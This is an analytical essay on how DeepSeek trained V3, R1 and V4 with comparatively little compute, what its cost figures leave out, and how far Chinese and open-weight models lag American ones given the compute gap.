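DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, looks like the opposite of Meta because it has excellent methods but comparatively few chips. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model nearly as good as the best American ones, and said the training run cost $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which builds on V3 and reasons at length before it answers. Nvidia's shares then fell by about 17%, apparently because investors thought AI companies would need far fewer chips. If they were right, a large stock of compute is worth much less than the complementarity argument assumes.

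### How V3 got by with less

Most of the saving came from a fairly old idea, the mixture of experts. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of V3's layers contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks the top eight. A shared expert also processes every token.

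Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty to discourage this, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number $b_i$ to each expert's score $s_i$ and picked the experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$. After each training step, it lowered $b_i$ for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few. The weight given to each chosen expert's output still depended only on the original scores.

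V3 also uses the latent attention that DeepSeek had introduced in V2. When a transformer writes text, it compares the current token with a "key" for every earlier token and combines the matching "values", so it has to keep all those keys and values in memory. Latent attention stores a compressed version. If $h_t$ is the model's internal representation of token $t$, then

$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{K} c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{V} c_t$$

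The matrix $W^D$ shrinks $h_t$ to a short list of numbers, $c_t$, and the other two matrices rebuild the keys and values from it. For each token in every layer, V3 stores the 512 numbers in $c_t$ and 64 more that encode the token's position. Ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would store 32,768, or 57 times as many. Storing fewer numbers reduces the memory needed to run the finished model. It also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model has to write millions of practice answers, but it hardly reduces the operations needed for the main training run.

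DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. To save time, it did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so one very large value can leave too little precision for the rest. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up 8-bit products, which could cause errors of nearly 2% in a long sum. To reduce these errors, its code moved the running total to a more precise format after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision.

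The slow links were a problem because the experts sit on different chips, and each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. In V3 these transfers took about as long as the calculations, so chips that waited for every transfer would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip transfer data for one piece of work while it calculates another. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

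### Where the saving came from

By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took

$$C = 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ floating-point operations to train. That is 11.5 times as many as V3, which performed at least as well.

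Chip-hours fell by nearly the same factor as the number of operations. V3's full training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, while Josephson gives about 30.84 million hours on H100s for the Llama model, 11 times as many. Each company therefore got roughly $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ useful operations from a chip-hour, so nearly all of DeepSeek's saving came from doing fewer operations. DualPipe and 8-bit training made up for slow links and an architecture that is awkward to run, but they did not make DeepSeek's chips more productive than Meta's.

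Training V3 was still far beyond a small team's means. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 groups and spread each group's experts over 64 chips, so this layout needed 1,024 chips. V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training would take about 40 years on the eight H100s used in the Muon contest.

Even checking one of the methods took a lot of compute. Before relying on 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and found that the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. The larger model was about the size of V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so one such run takes about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is slightly more than Moonshot used to train its 16-billion-parameter Muon model. A small team might have thought of fine-grained 8-bit training, but it would have had trouble testing whether the method worked reliably at this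 size.

### What the 5.6 million dollars leaves out

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. At the same price, the Llama run would have cost about $62 million. Comparing the two runs is fairer than comparing DeepSeek's figure with the billions that American companies spend on chips, staff and research altogether.

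The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out wages and the cost of buying the cluster. The last stage of V3's training appears to have needed especially little compute, at 5,000 chip-hours, partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of an internal R1-type model that DeepSeek had already trained.

| What the figure covers | Amount in dollars | Basis |
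|---|---|---|
| V3's final training, all stages | 5.6 million | Chip-hours at an assumed rent |
| R1's additional training | 0.3 million | Chip-hours at an assumed rent |
| The 2,048 chips that trained V3 | about 41 million | Assumes 20,000 dollars per chip |
| The whole V3 project | tens to hundreds of millions | Outside estimates |
| All the Hopper chips DeepSeek reportedly owned | about 1 billion | Unconfirmed reports from early 2025 |

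The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives the range for the whole project. The range is too wide to be very useful, but a rough check suggests the lower part is plausible. If V3's final run used 10% of research and development compute, as final runs reportedly did at OpenAI in 2024, the project's compute would have cost about $56 million at rental prices.

The number of chips DeepSeek owned matters more to the argument but is less certain. Amodei cited reports of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation (a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s), and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* attributes the number to a best guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, and contrasts it with the 10,000 older A100s that DeepSeek acknowledged.

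Even the chips DeepSeek acknowledged having put it well ahead of most start-ups. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a translated article from the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, reported that the fund had spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster with 1,100 GPUs and then a billion yuan on one with about 10,000 A100s. The article said that, judging by computing power alone, High-Flyer could have trained its own ChatGPT before many large companies could.

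### How R1 learned to reason

R1 began as an experiment in reinforcement learning. Starting from the base version of V3, DeepSeek had the model attempt problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received a reward $r_i$ for being correct and in the right format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

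$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Each correct answer then gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A widely used older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the reward the model is likely to earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute.

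*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that over 10,400 training steps, a model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write much longer answers and check its own work. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained the released R1 in several further stages, using about 800,000 worked examples.

GRPO only works with a base model that is already fairly good. It learns by comparing the rewards of answers to the same question, and 16 wrong answers all earn the same reward for correctness. All 16 attempts fail about 7% of the time if each has a 15.6% chance of success, but 98% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance. A team with the same algorithm but a weak base model would waste almost all the compute it used on hard questions. The insight behind R1 helped DeepSeek so much because the company already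 had a strong base model, V3.

In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that R1's additional training had taken 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800 chips. At two dollars an hour that is $294,000, which many headlines presented as the cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that this was on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also leaves out staff, the people who edited and checked examples of reasoning, and earlier trials on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, those trials gave the team the confidence to scale up.

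### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

In early 2025, some people took these results to mean that compute mattered less than previously thought. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with few chips were learning to use them better.

Amodei replied that V3 was roughly where the existing trend would have put it. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven to ten months earlier for "a few $10M's", and he said it was still better in some respects, especially at programming. In DeepSeek's own tests, Sonnet solved 50.8% of a set of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for V3.

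Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind the American models on the scaling curve. On those estimates, a Chinese model could cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models and still be on trend. V3 would have beaten the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than 45 million dollars to train.

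The comparison with Llama is less favourable to Amodei's argument, because V3 needed 11.5 times less compute than a Llama model released only five months earlier. Epoch AI, which also considered V3 fairly normal, estimates in an essay that the compute needed for the first stage of training falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an 11.5-fold saving would take more than two years.

Both comparisons make sense if Anthropic and its closest rivals had found similar savings and kept them secret, while Meta had stayed with a simple dense design. V3 would then have been a large advance on public knowledge but only a modest improvement on what the frontier companies knew. Outsiders can't check this, and Amodei had reasons to play down V3, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for stronger export controls.

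His other argument, which doesn't depend on the trend, was that American companies would apply any of DeepSeek's improvements they lacked to training runs costing billions of dollars. He also thought R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore afford to produce good reasoning models, but he expected that to end as spending rose.

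### Why efficiency can raise spending on compute

Amodei's forecast assumes that companies will spend their savings on more compute. Some people defended this assumption in early 2025 by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total consumption. The Epoch AI essay rejects the analogy because economists now find that energy efficiency usually reduces energy use. It argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, here between AI and everything else that people pay for.

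While AI is a small part of the economy, spending on it changes roughly in proportion to $p^{\,1-\sigma}$, where $p$ is its price. If better algorithms halve the price, spending rises by 41% when AI can easily replace other things ($\sigma = 1.5$) and falls by 29% when it can't ($\sigma = 0.5$).

Spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly, which suggests that $\sigma$ has been above 1, though spending might have grown for other reasons. The essay also gives a mechanism, the performance effect. According to the essay, latent attention, the new load balancing and shared experts should improve models even at sizes nobody has yet trained, which makes very large runs more attractive. Josephson likewise thinks V3's most important methods work best at scale, although his team lacked the compute to test a mixture of experts.

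This could end as it did for computers, whose share of GDP rose to about 1% by 2000 as they became cheaper, then fell after the dot-com crash, possibly because most customers had what they needed. The essay expects the same for AI if progress stalls at roughly the level of a chatbot. But if AI becomes capable of most remote work, companies could spend on compute what they now spend on wages. So far, Epoch and Amodei look closer to right than the investors who sold Nvidia. Anthropic made agreements for over 10 gigawatts of capacity more than a year after R1.

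### DeepSeek's next models

DeepSeek also used its efficiency gains to build bigger models. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The same rule of thumb gives their approximate training compute, excluding reinforcement learning and the extra computation for very long texts.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
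| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 1× |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.8× |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 3× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 11.5× |

Before the later stages of training, V4-Flash already outperformed V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek could have stopped there and saved money, but it went on to train V4-Pro with three times the compute of V3. V4-Pro was much better at recalling facts, scoring 55.2 on one test where V4-Flash scored 30.1. V4-Flash is an example of the access effect, and V4-Pro is an example of the performance effect.

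V4 has a new form of attention that also compresses across tokens. Some layers merge the stored entries for every four tokens into one and use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per new token and 10% of the memory that V3.2 needs. DeepSeek trained both V4 models mainly with a modified version of the Muon optimizer, so it benefited from other people's published ideas as well as contributing its own.

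Scaling up brought new problems. V3 had trained smoothly, but V4's loss repeatedly jumped during training, and restarting from an earlier point helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. It capped those values and, after a jump, temporarily chose experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. The team admits it doesn't fully understand why these fixes work.

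*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. By the table's count, V4-Pro used about a fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because the estimate for Grok 4 includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's methods still require chips, but they may give it more choice about whose chips it uses. The V4 team wrote code that overlaps communication with calculation more finely than DualPipe did, and tested it on Nvidia and Huawei hardware. In ordinary use, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this code as with strong versions that lacked the overlap. These results mostly concern running a finished model, so they don't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes training on Huawei's chips, but only post-training, the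 later stages that start from an existing model.

Chip supply is still limited. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Huxiu rates one version of that chip as roughly equal to the H100 of 2022, and reports that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, so DeepSeek's share would be about 2%. Using the chips also takes up engineers' time, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counts as part of the burden of China's chip shortage.

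### Liang Wenfeng on what holds DeepSeek back

In July 2026, remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made at a meeting with investors in May appeared online, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes in which Liang attributes all the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were authentic.

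According to the minutes, DeepSeek thought it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. If compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a developer with a twentieth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods would be about 22 months behind. Better methods, whether its own or copied, would then have shortened DeepSeek's lag by four to ten months. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a much shorter lag of three to six months, but only for reasoning tests. Liang also had a reason to emphasize the shortage of chips, since he was raising money that could pay for more.

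According to the minutes, DeepSeek's total compute was equivalent to about 20,000 H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months. That is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 chips reported in early 2025. Many of the 50,000 may have been H20s, which do far fewer operations per second, but the recent deliveries suggest that DeepSeek had the equivalent of well under 20,000 H-series GPUs for most of its history. If so, Amodei was wrong to say that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, and its engineers deserve more of the credit for its results.

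Liang estimated that the largest models now have roughly 800 billion active parameters, and he doubted that DeepSeek could afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on compute. The final run alone would use only a small part of that funding. Training such a model on 33 trillion tokens, as many as V4-Pro used, would take about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. At V3's efficiency and two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about 260 million dollars, and DeepSeek had just raised 7.4 billion. But the run would occupy 20,000 H800s for about nine months, with none left for experiments or customers. Liang was presumably counting all the costs that DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars for V3 had excluded.

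An unofficial transcript of the meeting, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), complicates his claim that compute explains everything. Liang describes a shortage of expertly labelled data and says the bottleneck is time, because American companies started earlier. He says neither money nor chips would speed up this work, which half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing. He also says that open-ended research into new ideas needs very few chips. This fits Barnett's finding that many useful methods took little compute to invent, and suggests that DeepSeek's shortage of compute limits its ability to use new ideas more than its ability to come up with them.

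### Which premises hold up?

DeepSeek is good evidence that capability requires several inputs at once. GRPO needed a strong base model, and the base model needed about 2,000 chips and engineers who could work around the slow links between them. But it also shows that methods can replace a surprising amount of compute, since Meta used 11.5 times as much to produce a model that was no better.

The premise that some developers hold far more of the scarce inputs than others looks weaker for 2024 than for 2026. In 2024, a cluster worth perhaps 41 million dollars was enough to train a model less than a year behind the best. In its early days, according to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek was funded entirely by High-Flyer and had no plans to raise money. By May 2026, DeepSeek had accepted over 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang, who still considered the largest models out of reach.

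The case provides little evidence about how fast an outsider can get chips, because High-Flyer had bought thousands of them before DeepSeek existed. DeepSeek's later experience supports the premise that getting chips takes time, at least for a company under export controls. If the minutes are right, most of DeepSeek's compute arrived more than a year after R1 made it famous.

There is stronger evidence that rivals learn an insight quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's reasoning from users. By January, R1 had matched the full version of o1 on AIME (79.8% to 79.2%), although it was a few points behind on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek was more than four months behind OpenAI's discovery, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before the preview. DeepSeek was also well prepared, having published GRPO earlier in 2024.

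But in this case the insight spread from an incumbent to a developer with less compute. That supports the conclusion that nobody keeps a decisive lead through an idea alone, but not that incumbents gain most. DeepSeek's own methods would be a better test of whether incumbents gain most, since DeepSeek published them. Chinese rivals adopted latent attention within about a year, but the largest American companies rarely disclose their architectures, so nobody outside them knows how much they gained.

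## Have developers with less compute closed the gap since early 2025?

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched a score that an American model had first reached 130 days earlier. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the same index. Both figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which is one of the more favourable measurements for the followers. Several others suggest that the followers have lost a little ground since R1. But all of these measurements put the current gap at under a year, even though American developers have roughly ten times as much compute.

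### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. Dan Wang gives the same ratio in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026) puts it at about 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

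*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye identified the Horinger campus's cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably there. They concluded that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

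The gap between the largest sites will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than double the present figure. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest site anywhere has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

However, Chinese developers can use chips that are not in China. ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China has access to a million H100-equivalents of foreign cloud computing in 2026 and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is 12 times the capacity of Horinger. It is also more than Huawei's total sales of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, by March 2026, which were about 690,000 H100-equivalents based on Cottier and Bye's figures. Estimates that assign chips to the country where they end up would not include this rented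 compute in China's total.

The shortage would be much worse without foreign chips, because Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). The complementarity argument is about how one developer compares with another, which none of these ratios measures. The calculations below use 10 to 1 as a round figure.

### How large is the capability gap?

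Researchers have measured capability in more ways than they have measured compute, and their capability results agree less. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and GPT-5 scores 150. Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which use private data. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index uses Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer (The Next Web, 2026).

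| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
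| The Next Web | Chinese and American models on Arena, March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% |

The 2.7% figure makes the gap look smaller than it is. It is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464, but Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of a score means very little. Under the usual rating formula, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points in May 2023, which corresponds to at least 85%. The gap is much smaller now than it was in 2023. But R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, so by this measure Chinese developers were slightly further behind in March 2026 than they had been a year earlier.

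Raschka's lags are short partly because he counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a closed model first matched or exceeded its score. The closed model often exceeded that score by a good margin, so American developers may have been able to reach it earlier. Epoch's figures show how much this can matter. The best American score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 8 points equals a lag of about seven months, compared with the four months Epoch reports for open-weight models.

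The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, when the model was 52 days behind. The lag had reached 64 days when Moonshot released the weights 12 days later, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a Chinese developer releases something better. An average over several months will therefore be longer than the lag on the day of a launch, when most of the headlines appear.

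The difference between public and private tests is harder to dismiss as an effect of how results are counted. Kimi's results suggest that practice on similar tasks may partly explain it. When K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (all 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came 13th on Agent Arena (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*), which measures signs of success and failure in people's own work with AI agents, such as complaints, corrections and commands that produce errors. K3.1 Pro's rank is based on more than 17,500 sessions. Several versions of the same American models may be ranked above it, so 13th is probably less bad than it sounds.

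The gap also varies by subject. In a British and American study in July, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall for hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Repeating the study with K3.1 Pro would not show whether Moonshot has caught up, because the company deliberately reduced the new model's ability to write working attacks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

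### How long a lag should a compute shortage cause?

Suppose that the leader has $R$ times as much compute as the follower, that both increase their compute by a factor of $g$ a year, and that algorithms available to both improve by a factor of $a$ a year. The follower then reaches any given level of effective compute later than the leader by

$$L = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln (g\,a)} \text{ months}$$

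*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010. With $R = 10$ and no algorithmic progress, the lag is about 20 months. If shared algorithms also improve 3× a year, the lag falls to 11 months, because the follower gets better methods as well as more chips.

Both rates are assumptions, and there are newer figures for each. The record size for a data centre doubles every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3× a year. The table also uses the rates from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which are about 5× for training compute and 2× to 6× for algorithms.

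| Compute ratio | Growth in compute per year | Shared algorithmic progress per year | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1× | None | 20 months |
| 10 | 4.1× | 3× | 11 months |
| 7 | 4.1× | 3× | 9 months |
| 10 | 3.3× | 3× | 12 months |
| 10 | 5× | 2× | 12 months |
| 10 | 5× | 6× | 8 months |

With shared algorithms, the predicted lag is roughly 8 to 12 months. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests fits this well, and if those tests are the best guide, no further explanation is needed. Epoch's average of seven months is slightly below the predicted range, and the lags of three or four months are far below it.

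The formula can also be turned around to find how much more the follower must be getting from each unit of compute:

$$x = \frac{R}{(g\,a)^{L/12}}$$

With $R = 10$ and $g\,a = 12.3$, a follower nine months behind the leader must be 1.5 times as efficient as the leader. That factor rises to 2.3 for a lag of seven months, 4.3 for four months, and 5.3 for Kimi's 93 days. Errors in the inputs could easily produce a factor of 1.5, but a factor of 5 would be a remarkable advantage for one developer's methods, unless something else is shortening the lag.

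Diminishing returns, the basis of the meek models argument, don't affect this prediction, because developers that follow the same curve still reach each point on it the same number of months apart. A more serious problem is that $R$ should be the ratio between training runs, but the available estimates cover all compute. American companies use a lot of their compute to run experiments and serve customers. If Chinese developers use a larger share of theirs to train their best model, the relevant ratio is below 10. The model also assumes that both sides' compute grows equally fast, which the projection for Horinger makes doubtful.

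### What could make the lag so short?

Shared methods already account for the fall from 20 months to 11. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that a company can also learn a lot about a rival's model just by talking to it. This supports the assumption that followers get most of the leaders' improvements. Learning from a rival's model can shorten the lag further only if it gives followers something extra, such as knowing which experiments failed, so that they can use their own compute on what works.

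Chinese developers tend to prefer better efficiency as the explanation. Policy researcher Kyle Chan likewise testified to a US congressional committee that efficiency is one of the industry's main aims, partly because large-scale compute and capital are hard to get and partly because of Beijing's policies. Epoch's data offer some support. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 after about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 11 times as much. Shared efficiency progress of 3× a year would explain a factor of only about 1.7 between the two dates. But Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", and the uncertainty in the scores is several times larger than the difference between them.

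The same data contain a closer match between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. Each took just under $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. OpenAI's model scored 140.8 and Alibaba's 145.8. Alibaba may have had better methods. But OpenAI gave gpt-oss away, so it had little reason to use its best methods, and Alibaba's model would also have scored higher if it had been trained on a stronger model's answers or on tasks like those in the tests. Scores and training compute alone can't distinguish these possibilities. To do that, somebody would have to train a model with the published methods and clean data, then test it on private questions.

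Distillation probably contributes something, as TIME also suggests, but K3.1 Pro seems to be more than an imitation of other models. In Moonshot's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 65.7, while Fable 5.1 scored 57.9 and GPT-6 Astra 58.2. A model trained only to imitate those two would be unlikely to beat both by more than seven points. Moonshot could also have distilled Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 66.4, though that model had not been available for long. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, and the main difference is that it received much more reinforcement learning.

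Renting chips overseas would shorten the lag by giving the follower more compute. At the rates used above, each halving of $R$ shortens the predicted lag by 3.3 months. If rented chips doubled Chinese developers' compute, the predicted lag would fall from 11 months to less than eight, which is close to Epoch's average. Rental could therefore explain much of the difference without the followers having any special skill. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, so this is in principle one of the easier explanations to check.

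Training aimed at benchmarks would make the lag look shorter than it is. The best available estimate of this effect is about four months, the difference between the lags measured on public and private tests. That may be too high, because people who write private tests often choose harder or more unusual tasks, and models from developers with less compute might do worse on those anyway. Repeating an old public test with newly written questions of the same kind would separate the effect of benchmark training from that of harder tasks, since a model trained for the original test should lose more points than its rivals.

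Unreleased models have the same effect, because all these comparisons use models that the public can try. Raschka accepts that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold a finished model for three months on average and Chinese companies for one, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one. Governments can also delay public access. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 appeared a month after the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The private lag is what matters here, because a dangerous lead could begin with a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Only the companies can supply the dates needed to calculate that lag.

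American restrictions may soon show how much smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation matter. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes how Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three at once in November 2026. He expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also gives nine months as the upper end. If the lead does grow, it will be hard to tell which of the three was responsible, though the timing might help. Developers use distilled answers late in training, so losing them should affect the next few releases, while a shortage of chips should matter most when developers need a new and larger base model. If the lead hardly changes, efficiency becomes a much better explanation for how Chinese developers have kept up.

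### Does the gap reopen after each advance?

If the complementarity argument is right, the leaders should reopen the gap each time a follower narrows it through efficiency, by adopting the follower's methods and using their greater compute.

The gap narrowed fastest at the start of 2025. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a method similar to Raschka's, finds that DeepSeek's V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap in the series. Less than a month later, R1 was a little over four months behind by Raschka's count. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around this time. DeepSeek narrowed the gap by adopting OpenAI's insight about reasoning models.

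The gap then grew again, as Epoch's scores show.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.3) | 3 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 8 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the small fall in 2026 means little, but the growth during 2025 is probably real. The leaders did not need DeepSeek's methods to start that growth, since OpenAI had announced o3, which scored about 147, in December 2024, a month before R1 came out.

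Arena's ratings show that the gap later reopened. Tunguz, an investor, writes that open and closed models had similar ratings for nearly a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 moved ahead. He attributes this to better architectures and to the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That would fit the expected sequence, though he doesn't try to separate the effects of the two.

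The most recent cycle was faster. In July 2026, analysts told Shen that K3 could narrow the gap to weeks (*Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, but in October K3.1 Pro was within 52 days and three points from the top of Artificial Analysis's main index. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap widened partly because Artificial Analysis had introduced harder tests. On the index with a constant scale, K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Fable 5.2 had 368.

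So the gap tends to reopen within months. The leaders may reopen it by absorbing the followers' methods, but that is much less clear, since they could also be finding enough improvements of their own.

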